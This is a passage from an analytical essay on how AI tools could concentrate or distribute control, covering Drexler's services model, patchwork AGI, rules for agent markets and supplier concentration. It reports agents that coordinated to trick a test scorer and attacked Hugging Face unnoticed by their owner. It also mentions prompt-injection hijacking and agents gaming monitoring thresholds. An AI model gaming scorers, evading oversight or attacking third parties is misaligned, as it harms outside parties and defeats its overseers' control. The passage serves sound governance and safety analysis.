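He says collusion is easier when the colluders are few and similar, deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if some of them defect. Designers can reverse each of these conditions, and often have ordinary practical reasons to do so. Competing proposals tend to improve the answer, and a varied set of critics catches more mistakes. Developers can also start a fresh copy of a service for each problem, with no memory of earlier favours, and give it only the information it needs. If the plan for the grid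 runs both main lines through one valley, where a single fire could cut them, one critic that reports the problem is enough to end the conspiracy.

Drexler also considers a worst case, in which superintelligent systems cannot communicate but each infers that the others exist and decides to cooperate with them. He argues that systems this capable would also infer that some of the others had different designs and served as judges or competitors, so they would recognise deception as too risky.

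Drexler bases this argument on design principles and offers no experiment to support it. The argument assumes that developers can control what each service sees and remembers. That is plausible for a service that answers one question and shuts down, but much less so for agents that keep long memories, browse the internet and work in shared files.

Drexler's conditions also imply that the few companies that develop the leading models could collude more easily than the AI services they sell. These companies have similar commercial interests, deal with the same customers and governments year after year, and can see one another's products and prices.

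### Later proposals

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants the world to hold off on building AI that could replace people. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he defines tool AI as AI that does not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general, but it is weak and waits for instructions. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is superhuman but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but need much more care, and he would rule out systems that have all three at a high level.

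Unlike Karnofsky's tools, Aguirre's bidding bot acts without asking anyone. His definition also allows limited parts to be combined into a general and highly capable system, as long as people can monitor how the parts work together. It doesn't require more than one controller, so one company could own every part. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that works on emerging technologies, has also written a scenario of a world that relies on tool AI in 2035.

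Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose building many small models that each surpass human experts in one field. They call this domain-specific superintelligence. To build one of these models, developers use reliable texts to map facts such as which drug blocks which protein. They use the map to generate exercises that require several facts in sequence, then train a small model on those exercises. An orchestrator splits questions that cross fields among the models. For example, it might send parts of a question about diabetic kidney disease to models for diabetes, kidneys, the heart and drugs. Another stage checks the combined answer against clinical guidelines, and a person makes any irreversible decision.

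The strongest evidence for the proposal comes from medicine. Researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters on exercises that required linking at most three facts. It then answered questions that needed four or five, and did better on the hardest ones than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two much larger general models. Both have since had stronger successors, so the result doesn't show that small specialized models can stay ahead. Belova and colleagues also argue that larger general models are bringing diminishing returns, but recent scores on Epoch AI's index are evidence against this.

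The small size of these models matters more for control. A model with 8 billion parameters can answer a short question on a laptop in about 0.4 seconds, using around 7 watts. A farmer in rural Kenya could keep an agricultural adviser on her phone that works offline. If its maker went bankrupt or fell out with her government, she would still have it. A hospital or university could build, test and run its own model without an AI company's permission.

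Other parts of the design would make control more centralised. Whoever runs the orchestrator decides which specialists receive questions, and could quietly stop using one whose answers were inconvenient. Developers can save money by adapting existing base models, which might leave many specialists with the same hidden faults. The researchers have filed patent applications on some of the building blocks, and a patent holder can decide who may use a method.

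Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect billions of people to interact with a far larger number of AI agents. They want institutions that make the agents check one another, and do not ask that AI remain a tool. They compare these institutions to a courtroom, which works because judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles regardless of who fills them. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring system for discrimination. A court's AI might test whether a government department's risk assessments meet constitutional standards, and companies' AI could check the government's in turn. Without such systems, they argue, a financial regulator would have to send graduates with spreadsheets to investigate collusion among AI trading platforms.

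Under their proposal, many independent bodies could control highly autonomous agents, whereas Drexler's model tends to combine distributed control with limited autonomy. If the aim is to prevent anyone from taking control, the independent auditors may matter more than whether each system waits for a person's approval.

The evidence in the paper is mostly about accuracy. The researchers found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate among several viewpoints as they work through a problem, and that amplifying this debate improves their answers. But these viewpoints all belong to one model, which whoever runs it can change or switch off. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, share out a task and combine the results, but this adds more agents without adding more controllers.

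They take the principle that power must check power from the founders of the United States. James Madison, one of those founders, also thought each branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. By the same reasoning, a court's AI that audits a government department would be a poor check if the department had bought and configured it and could cancel the contract.

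Drexler's recent paper *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which Clark quotes in *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), also focuses on institutions. Under his framework, competing models would propose plans, people would choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems, and specialised systems would carry out limited tasks with fixed authority and budgets. Drexler compares this to how large organisations sent spacecraft to the Moon, although no single person understood the whole project. He adds that AI can be more stable and easier to steer than human staff, who have ambitions of their own.

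That last advantage could make it easier to concentrate control, because staff with their own ambitions might also refuse an order. In the grid example, a laboratory where engineers still read the test results is a better safeguard than one where an AI signs the certificate on the director's instructions.

Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, says his research agents read thousands of papers while he went for a walk. He plans to add "lieutenant" agents that will give the others work while he sleeps, but all of the agents will work for him, however many he adds.

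### Misuse and ownership

Separate services make an action harder when it needs several people's consent. The minister cannot build her switch without the engineers, the laboratory and the regulator, but a criminal does not need their consent to attack the finished grid. If he can buy a service that finds weaknesses in software, wide access makes him more powerful and nobody has a chance to refuse.

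Drexler accepts that AI services could empower people with bad intentions in ways nobody has yet imagined. He also expects companies to offer services that harm the people who enjoy them, such as addictive games and messages designed to appeal regardless of truth. Services that can build almost anything could also build dangerous agents, including ones that try to make as much money as possible. He thinks someone will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it. He answers that advanced services could also detect and defend against such threats. This leaves open whether defenders would have services as good as the attackers'.

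Aguirre gives the example of a rich person who wants a chemical weapon. Today that person would have to find chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. A capable AI tool could supply the same expertise without the risk that a chemist refuses or calls the police. Aguirre therefore wants strong restrictions on which powerful systems developers may release for anyone to modify. Fewer people would then control the most capable tools, and he acknowledges an acute tension between decentralising AI and keeping it safe.

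Aguirre also doubts that tools would spread power by themselves. Even if nobody built AI more capable than people, large companies could use AI tools to gain power, and governments could use them to keep it. He expects technology companies' assistants to replace search engines and news feeds as the main way to influence customers. An assistant's supplier could influence far more than the shopping that Muse handles, including which doctor a person picks and what she reads about an election, even if she makes every decision herself.

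In Drexler's model, many independent groups could automate their research and exchange services, but one company could also gain a runaway lead by keeping the best development tools to itself. Drexler suggests that policymakers might prefer to divide complementary capabilities among organisations, so that each depends on the others. The technology would not produce this division by itself, so a government would have to arrange it or companies would have to agree to it.

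Even a market divided among many companies needs someone to coordinate the work. *Orchestrating Intelligence* warns that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities itself. In the grid example, a company might offer the ministry a single convenient service that passes documents between the engineering firms, the laboratory and the regulator. The company could then decide which criticisms reached the regulator and which plans the laboratory tested first, even though it would not design or approve anything itself.

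## How separate tools come to act as one system, and rules that keep them apart

A ministry would hire such a coordinating service mainly to save work. Without it, a civil servant has to log in to each AI service, read the result and enter it into the next one. A coordinator with access to every account could do all of that overnight, which makes it far more useful than twenty separate products. Separate tools can therefore start to work as one system, even if nobody sets out to build one, once their customers connect them and remove the people who passed results between them.

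### The cost of asking a person

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will tend to replace tools, partly because waiting for people causes delay. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, faster software can never make the whole process more than 1/h times as fast. Suppose a hospital's software spends nine minutes preparing a drug order and a pharmacist spends one minute approving it. Removing her would save only a tenth of the time. If a new version of the software prepares the order in about five seconds, her minute becomes more than 90 per cent of the wait. Removing her would then make ordering about twelve times as fast, so the hospital has a much stronger reason to do it.

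The approver may also contribute less as the software improves. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Similarly, a pharmacist who has approved three hundred correct orders in a row may stop reading them closely. She would then have very little control over the process, even if she still approved every order.

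Branwen also argues that agents learn better than tools. A tool that predicts which chemicals will make good drugs has to learn from whatever data its makers supply, while an agent could order the most informative experiment. Similarly, clinical researchers who check results as they arrive can often stop a trial after a fraction of the planned patients. An agent can also limit itself to giving advice, so with enough data to learn when acting does not help, it should do at least as well as a tool.

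Language models are mixed evidence on whether an AI must act to learn. They acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, which required no action. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* attributes much of their recent skill as agents to practice on tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. Agents still struggle in fields like law, where a qualified person has to judge each answer. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that engineers cannot keep a capable AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven.

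Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of a whole fleet failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

### Strategic decisions and the size of a service

Delay matters less for the strategic decisions that Drexler expects people to keep for themselves. He points out that a slow decision can still allow a fast response. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice. A hospital board could likewise spend a month debating how to share out beds in an epidemic, then let software apply the plan within minutes when one begins months later. Drexler adds that senior decision-makers will want to keep their authority, and probably will unless someone more powerful removes them.

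That prediction fits the hospital's board much better than its pharmacist. Senior people can keep making the strategic choices while software takes over hundreds of routine approvals below them, each of which gave someone a chance to refuse. An organisation that followed Drexler's advice exactly could still end up with far fewer people able to obstruct a bad order.

The economist Robin Hanson examines another part of Drexler's model in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He uses "large lump" to mean a service that covers a wide range of tasks and would become much less efficient if split up. Drexler's critics expect large lumps. Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes, notes that in computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task at once overtook systems engineers had assembled from parts. Peter McCluskey worries that if people had to check every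 subtask of cancer research, a cure might arrive hours or months later than it would with a single agent.

Hanson replies that people who expect one huge, unstructured AI are ignoring the history of firms. Most scholars today doubt that even unregulated firms would grow into the few giant monopolies Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a useful contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy it.

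However, AI may change the costs of managing work inside a company and of buying it from outsiders. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AI agents can exchange information very quickly, may be copies of one model, and could all deal directly with one coordinator. A company of agents might therefore not need the layers of managers that a large company of people needs. That would make management cheaper and favour large services. But common standards also make it easier and cheaper to buy from outsiders, which would favour small services that work together. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, for example, lets an AI system use tools made by other companies.

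### What companies and consumers have adopted

Businesses have so far given agents freedom mainly where mistakes are easy to catch. The Gradient Institute, which wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the Australian government, consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in 2026 and found two main patterns. Firms used fairly flexible agents internally, for example to write code or do research, because staff or software could check the output. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow jobs, such as extracting details from submitted documents, and strict limits on what they could do. Most start-ups the institute knew of also sold narrowly limited agents.

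Firms rarely connected agents on purpose. Coding products were an exception, since they start extra agents to work on parts of a job in parallel. But the institute had not yet seen a firm deliberately link agents across several business functions. ServiceNow already sells an orchestrator for this, so caution probably held firms back more than a lack of products did. The institute spoke to only some firms, and the market changes quickly.

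Consumers have moved faster than businesses because they need nobody's approval. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, can check in to flights and manage personal accounts. It quickly became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub. That same month, Mastercard began letting some customers of two Australian banks authorise an agent to pay for purchases. Muse and Dots already resemble the kind of coordinator that many businesses have hesitated to install, one with access to every account.

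The record of 2025 and 2026 therefore supports Branwen on consumer products and coding, and Drexler on work where a firm could lose its reputation or licence over an error. Hanson's small services have also survived, but a personal agent may now choose which of them a customer uses.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what might happen if connections between agents spread. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, this general ability first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Most safety research instead assumes that one developer will build AGI as a single system.

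They illustrate the idea with a financial report. One agent asks a second to find market news and company filings, a third to extract revenue and profit from the filings, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trend. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. A network that could do the same across enough fields would be general, even though each agent in it was narrow.

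Separate tools might come to act as one system gradually, as agents learn to buy skills from one another, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. It might also happen without an orchestrator. People could belong to the network too, doing physical or specialist jobs while the agents set the objectives. No company would announce such a system, and tests of individual agents would miss it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking which tasks groups of agents can complete together, and whether some groups have formed stable, heavily used connections.

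The paper presents this as a possibility and reports no experiment. The hypothesis depends on single models having large gaps in their abilities and on the best models costing too much for routine work. Those gaps have narrowed since December 2025, so a single model may well become general before a patchwork does. Control depends less on which comes first than on who owns the agents. A bank that owns all four agents in the example controls the whole patchwork. If four firms own them instead, any firm can withdraw its agent, but this gives it little power if the agent in charge can easily find a replacement.

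### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that were each meant to work alone began acting together. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on a difficult cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

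Faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete. These agents looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer, and a general method would help all of them. The agent that had started the main message board handed its work to another with a larger budget, which assigned several approaches to other agents. While active, this coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that came from the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

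Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a "sprawling hierarchy". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The company had the authority to stop them but could make little use of it while unaware of the attack.

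The incident shows that agents can form an organisation even when their owner intends to keep them apart. But these agents were very similar. They had one owner, took the same test and had nearly the same goal. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, estimates in a summary of the same title that one internal OpenAI model accounted for nearly all of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 per cent. Most of the agents also had little to lose by cooperating, since one agent's success did not obviously harm another. Even so, most of the agents in the test never took part, and at least one that found the board refused to join the attack because it recognised the attack as malicious.

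METR could not establish how often OpenAI's agents behave this way. The investigators looked at little beyond the week of 7 to 13 July and had no access to the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part, to analyse about 1,300 mostly very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong objected that an investigation on such terms is not independent. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because they come from two large sets of records that the investigators could compare.

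### Agents with different owners

Agents with different owners are more likely to have conflicting goals. A hospital's agent tries to buy gloves cheaply and a supplier's agent tries to sell them at a high price, so neither owner gains if its agent obeys the other's. Such agents can still act together when all of their owners profit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites research on German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In local markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent, at drivers' expense. The programs had no explicit way to communicate, but each could respond to its rivals' prices. Those programs were not language models, but agents built on language models have also colluded on prices in simulations.

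An attacker could also take over other people's agents by hiding instructions in the web pages and messages they read, since agents sometimes follow such instructions. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts to do this in 72 hours. If an attempt succeeded widely, one attacker could control agents belonging to many different owners.

Price collusion and hijacking are both serious, but neither resembles the division of labour that OpenAI's agents developed. The evidence for that division of labour comes from one company's models, and it does not show that a hospital's agents and its suppliers' agents would organise themselves the same way.

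### Who can act in each kind of network

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts networks of agents into three tiers according to the minimum set of rules that binds every agent in the network.

| Tier | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | A hospital's own agents order supplies and plan the wards | The hospital can change, restrict or stop every agent |
| Federated governance | The hospital's agents buy from suppliers' agents in a marketplace with agreed rules | Each organisation controls its own agents, and the marketplace can set terms, keep shared records and suspend members |
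| Open environments | The hospital's agent deals with unknown agents on the internet | The hospital can restrict its own agent or refuse to deal, and shared standards bind only those who adopt them |

An organisation can change tier without buying anything new. If a supplier's agent sends the hospital's agent a link to an unfamiliar site and the agent follows it, the hospital is operating in an open environment, perhaps without knowing it. In that environment, the hospital can either give its agent a job so narrow that a hostile agent could do little damage, or let it deal more widely but only with agents that have adopted recognised standards. The registers and reputation systems that would support those standards are still immature.

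OpenAI's agents started under one organization's governance and ended up inside the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face could cut off the agents' access but could not change or stop them.

The tiers also involve a trade-off between spreading control and being able to stop the whole network. Under singular governance, one organisation can stop everything, which makes it the only controller. Open environments can have many controllers, but none can stop the whole network. Most of the rules researchers have proposed need something like federated governance, in which independent owners agree to let a common body set limits.

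### Rules for a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in a controlled market that connects to the internet, banks and critical infrastructure only through monitored channels. They propose many overlapping safeguards because any one may fail, and acknowledge that many need further development. The plan's central conflict is that agents are valuable largely because they can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so is a possible way to escape the controlled market.

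Every agent in the market would need a permanent identity. A cryptographic key would let it sign messages in a way that others could check but not forge, and a central register would link the key to the agent's legal owner. Any agent it created would be linked to the same owner. A regulator could then find out whether thirty agents bidding for a hospital's glove contract belong to thirty suppliers or to one. The register would also make it harder for an agent that cheated to return under a new name. But a company might hide common ownership behind subsidiaries, and a register would not have prevented the July incident, because those agents all had the same known owner.

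An agent's permissions would cover only what its job required. It would register a role, such as data analyst, and the market's software would block anything outside that role. An agent that runs code could reach one that handles patient records only through a slow, monitored gateway. Permissions also have to stay current. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a buyer who authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

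Limiting permissions is probably the most direct way to keep tools apart, and also the hardest to maintain. An orchestrator saves its users less work with each account it cannot open, so they will keep asking for exceptions. A written rule is also not enough, as OpenAI discovered when its supposedly isolated agents found one another.

Liability would give owners a reason to resist those requests. When several agents jointly cause harm, it may be impossible to tell which was at fault. Corporate law handles a similar problem by holding a firm responsible instead of its individual employees, and Tomašev and colleagues think lawmakers could create something comparable for groups of agents. An agent might also have to deposit money before taking on risky work, and lose the deposit if it acted maliciously or negligently. Insurers could charge more for agents with poor safeguards.

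None of this works unless each organisation's records can be matched with the others'. Suppose the hospital's log shows an order for 1,000 boxes and the supplier's log shows 10,000. A court would need a shared record, signed by both sides, to find where the mistake arose. Good records would help less against price collusion, because the petrol stations' programs left no agreement for an investigator to find, and their owners had no reason to report a change that made them richer.

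Transaction limits would slow agents down or make excessive activity expensive. If a market charged a tenth of a cent for each message between agents, an agent that sent 200 messages to buy gloves would pay 20 cents, while one that sent ten million messages to search other agents for weaknesses would pay $10,000. The market could also delay large orders to give people time to cancel them, and cap the computing power any one owner or orchestrator could hold.

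Such a charge could instead concentrate control. Hanson says that taxing exchanges between firms, but not within them, encourages firms to grow. A hospital group could avoid the charge by running all of its agents itself, and a large supplier could offer to run all the agents for everyone else. Charging for messages inside a firm would remove this advantage, but the tax authority would find them very hard to count. Hanson makes a similar point about the fixed costs of complying with regulation, which a large company can spread over more sales. A cap on what one owner may hold does not encourage firms to grow in this way.

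Someone would also need the power to halt the market. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too sharply. In a market of agents, a breaker might trip when the number of transactions suddenly jumps or one group takes over much of the computing power. It could begin by slowing a few agents and, in a severe case, stop all nonessential activity. Agents might learn to stay just below a known threshold, so the operator would keep some thresholds secret. The operator would also need a record of every job an agent had passed to others, because those jobs could continue after the agent stopped. A hospital that depended on agents for its drug orders would need an exemption, or staff who still knew how to place an order by hand.

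Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch what the agents send each other without understanding how each one works inside. Drexler's critics, in Hanson's reading, also agree that the connections between services are easier to see than their insides. The July incident gives some reason for doubt, because OpenAI's records preserved the messages but the company did not notice the attack in progress. METR later used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyse roughly a week of activity. Regulators would need AI to watch a busy market, and they would then have to trust that AI too.

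### Who controls the rules

A body that could identify every agent, set its permissions and stop it would itself be extremely powerful. Tomašev and colleagues accept that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, might capture it and then disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. They call for ways to keep the governors accountable but do not work them out.

If the energy minister from the power grid example appointed the head of the register, that official could remove the consumer group's agents over a paperwork error and withdraw the independent laboratory's permission to run its tests. If a newspaper's agents began to search the contracts of the minister's department, the official could trip a circuit breaker. Each step would look like routine enforcement. The thresholds are kept secret so that agents cannot evade the rules, but that secrecy would also make it hard for the newspaper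 to prove that the official had abused them.

Agents might gain influence over the rules without a minister's help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes early work on reputation systems that rely on agents' reports about one another. A large group of agents could praise its own members and ruin a competitor's score, and no operator would be responsible for correcting the result.

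Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose dividing power among agents, software and people. Agents would vote on the working rules but could not change the founding rules. They would write the working rules as code on a public blockchain, a shared record that no participant can quietly alter, and conventional software would carry them out. People would settle disputes, and owners would face penalties if their agents misbehaved. Every owner could read the rules and see which service was doing which task, but not how each service worked inside.

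The people who start the system would still have considerable power. They write the founding rules and supply "clerk" agents, which register participants, run debates, inspect the process and turn decisions into code. The clerks cannot vote, but a dishonest one could refuse to register a newcomer or write code that differed subtly from what the agents had agreed. Ruan and Zhang restrict the clerks by contract and leave electing them to future work. They also assume that most owners are reasonable, which would offer little protection if one company owned most of the agents.

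A government could divide these powers without a blockchain. One agency could keep the register, another could order a halt, and a court could hear appeals. The minister would then have to win over several bodies, as she would to hide a switch in the power grid. But this would be slower, and agents could do a lot of damage while two agencies argued. A reasonable compromise would let one agency halt the market immediately, but the halt would end after a day unless the court renewed it.

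## How one supplier can control many tools

A register that links every agent to its owner would list the hospital's twenty products under twenty firms. It would probably not show that fourteen of those firms send their requests to the same base model. The hospital has no contract with that model's developer, and its managers may not know the developer's name, but the developer can take just an afternoon to change how all fourteen products behave. The developer's control depends largely on how quickly it can act and how quickly its customers can switch to another model.

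### What a supplier can do

The developer first influences a model through training, by choosing the text it learns from and the behaviour that is rewarded. These choices can affect which drug the model suggests when two are about equally good. Firms that build products on the model can add instructions and some training of their own, but they rarely see the original data and would struggle to find a bias they were not looking for. A secret loyalty added during the developer's training would reach every product built on the model. A firm that did find a problem could probably move a letter-drafting product to another developer's model within a few weeks, but moving an X-ray product might take a year because the firm would have to repeat its clinical tests and perhaps ask a regulator to approve the change.

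Developers also update models that customers already depend on. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people and praise bad ideas. The change was obvious enough that users noticed and complained, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. If an update made the hospital's ordering product favour one drug manufacturer slightly more often, the pharmacists might need months of records to notice. Business customers can often stay on a dated version of a model while they test the next one, but developers eventually retire old versions.

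Terms of use let a developer decide what its customers may build and sell. Some terms protect the public, such as bans on helping people make weapons. Others protect the developer, such as the leading companies' bans on using a model's output to train a competing one. A developer can also raise its prices or stop serving a whole industry. Customers may get a few weeks' notice, which is enough to move a simple product to another supplier but far too little for the X-ray firm.

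A supplier can act even faster by withdrawing access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude capacity available to Windsurf, a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf kept operating because it also offered other developers' models. A product that ran only on Claude would have had less than five days to find a replacement, and its maker might have made major concessions to avoid the cut-off.

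A developer may also see what its customers' products send to the model. Contracts often prohibit the developer from training on business customers' data, but it can still count their requests, see which products are growing, and launch its own version of the most successful one. A customer can stop sending data as soon as it decides to leave, but the developer keeps what it has already learned.

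Developers have powerful suppliers too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A cloud company could charge a developer more, reserve the newest chips for its own models or refuse to renew a contract. Fourteen products at the hospital would then become slower or more expensive because of a dispute between two companies the hospital had never dealt with.

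A large developer could not leave its cloud provider quickly. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Few companies have that much to spare, and Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found in June 2026 that demand for AI processing seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Replacing a chipmaker is even harder. A developer that moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's has to adapt its software, and designing its own chip would take years. But a chipmaker normally cannot switch off chips it has already sold, so its power comes mostly from deciding who gets new ones.

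### Measuring the concentration behind the products

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares of a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. If a thousand medical AI products have equal sales, each has 0.1 per cent of the market and the index is 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. Suppose all thousand run on models from three developers, whose shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Calculated from the developers' shares, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 1,000 when measured by product and about 2.6 when measured by developer.

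The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission treat a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger of the two smaller developers in the example would raise it by 1,200 points, to 5,000. An official who counted only products would miss this increase, because the market would still appear to have a thousand competitors.

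A recent survey by the venture capital firm a16z found that OpenAI received about 56 per cent of large companies' spending on AI models. The Decoder reports that the 100 executives surveyed expected OpenAI's share to be 53 per cent in 2026, and Anthropic's and Google's to be 18 per cent each. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, of about 3,500.

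The Decoder also notes that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, found a different leader. Its *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, from mid-2025, gave Anthropic 32 per cent of business use, OpenAI 25, Google 20 and Meta 9. Both surveys could be right, because a16z's measured spending and Menlo's measured use. Menlo's percentages give an index of at least 2,100, so the market exceeds the American threshold on either investor's figures.

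Cloud computing is less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the research firm Synergy's figures for the third quarter of 2026, when customers spent $168 billion. Amazon had 26 per cent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, followed by many smaller companies. The concentration index is about 1,400. But this market includes ordinary websites and data storage, and ownership of the computing power used for AI is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

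Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares five makers' AI chip shipments in the last quarter of 2025 by computing power. Nvidia supplied 65.5 per cent of the total and Google about 22 per cent, which gives a concentration index of about 4,800. Nvidia's share may have slipped a little since then. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put it at about three-fifths of AI computing power in November.

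| Market | Largest shares (per cent) | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models: large companies' spending, forecast for 2026 (a16z) | OpenAI 53, Anthropic 18, Google 18 | 3,500 | 2.9 |
| Cloud services, third quarter of 2026 (Haranas) | Amazon 26, Microsoft 19, Google 16 | 1,400 | 7 |
| AI chips, last quarter of 2025 (Voronoi) | Nvidia 66, Google 22, AMD 5 | 4,800 | 2.1 |

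The index measures each market separately, so it doesn't show when one company operates in several. Google has a large share of all three. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier this year, competes with Anthropic and Google in models and also rents computing capacity to both. Rivals may also share a supplier further up the supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the most advanced AI chips for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, so an earthquake near its factories could delay chips for all four.

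### When separate checkers share a fault

Products that depend on one supplier can also fail together without anyone intending it, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose the hospital uses three AI products to check every drug order, and each misses 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same dangerous order only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1³).

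Now suppose that half of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in the base model's knowledge of a new drug. That cause defeats all three checkers on 5 per cent of dangerous orders. On the remaining 95 per cent, each checker still misses some on its own, at a rate of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. The chance that all three miss is therefore

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501

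or about 5 per cent, which is fifty times the figure for independent checkers.

| Share of each checker's misses with a common cause | All three checkers miss | All ten checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Ten checkers that share even 1 per cent of their misses through a common cause are no safer than three that share none. When half the misses are shared, the hospital gains almost nothing from adding seven checkers to the original three. It would do better to replace one of the three with a checker that tends to miss different errors, such as a pharmacist or a conventional database of drug interactions.

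### How alike different models are

Buying checkers from different developers helps only if their models make different mistakes. Researchers have studied this problem as "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models acted for the companies that hire carriers. On the first day, the models agreed to an extreme degree on which carriers to choose. Whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to their choices. A popular carrier can raise its prices or run out of lorries, which pushes some customers elsewhere. When drug checkers all miss the same interaction, no change in price or capacity pushes any of them towards a different answer. The paper also describes an experiment by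 Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices in games that rewarded players for differing, while human players learned to vary theirs.

Code can become more alike in some ways but not in others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined code from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science contests. Programs that use random numbers need a starting value, and 42 is a popular choice because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. As programmers adopted AI assistants, 42 became much more common and coding style became more uniform, but overall approaches stayed as varied as before. The paper predicts less variety in approaches when people also let AI choose them, as they do with agents.

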